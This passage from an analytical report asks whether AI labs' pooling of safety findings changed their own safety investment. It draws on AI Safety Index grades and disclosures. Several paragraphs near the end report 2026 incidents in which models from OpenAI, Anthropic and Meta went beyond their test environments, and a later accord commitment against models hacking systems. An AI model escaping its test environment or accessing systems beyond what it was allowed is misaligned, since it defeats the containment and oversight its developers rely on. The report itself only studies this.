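| Z.ai | No | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | No | D | F | D | F |
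| DeepSeek | No | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F | D- | F |

The four Forum members did better than the other five companies, but membership may not be the reason. The Forum only admits companies with a record of safety work, so its members would probably have done better anyway. Their grades also changed in different ways, with Meta's rising, OpenAI's falling and the other two staying the same.

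The grades don't measure investment. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than any other area, so a lab could raise its grade by disclosing more about the same amount of work. This makes the index a particularly poor way to test whether sharing leads labs to invest more. Both editions in the table came out after the Forum's members signed their agreement. The Institute published an earlier edition in December 2024, before the agreement, but it used a different set of indicators.

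### Whether anything changed after sharing began

Researchers can't tell from these data whether pooling has raised or lowered any lab's own safety investment. Better figures would help but wouldn't be enough, because all the Forum's members joined the agreement together, so researchers can't compare early joiners with similar labs that joined later. Labs outside the agreement, such as xAI and DeepSeek, are too different from the members to show what the members would have done without it.

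The labs' growth makes any change in their safety effort even harder to interpret. If a lab doubled its safety staff in the year after it began to share, it might have hired more or fewer people without sharing, and no one could tell which from its own figures.

Individual decisions might be more revealing than totals, but nobody seems to have documented a lab dropping a safety project because a rival had already done the work. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders mainly because of its own results. Other labs may have cut back theirs after reading about those results, but labs have little reason to announce that they have stopped a project.

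A series of incidents in 2026 may be a better example of a rival's finding leading to more safety work. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments, and Meta reported a similar incident in early August. Anthropic disclosed another case in September. The timing fits the idea that the first report prompted the other companies to check their own tests, which would be new safety work, but they might have found the incidents anyway.

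The incidents also seem to have influenced the White House accord, whose six signatories all agreed that companies should make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this wording to the disclosures. Companies that had reported no such incident therefore took on the same commitment as those that had. Nobody knows what any of them has spent on keeping it. Because the companies disclosed the incidents publicly, the example is better evidence for openness than for private pooling.

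Labs may also match their rivals' disclosures about safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that xAI and Z.ai had begun to share more about how they assess risks, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. But its reviewers found the companies' assessments narrow and their outside evaluators not truly independent, so more disclosure didn't necessarily mean better safety work.

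Researchers could learn more from the standards body because it hasn't opened yet, so its members still have time to agree on one definition of safety work and record a baseline. The auditors that labs are due to hire by the end of December could check the baseline against payroll and computing records, which outsiders can't see.
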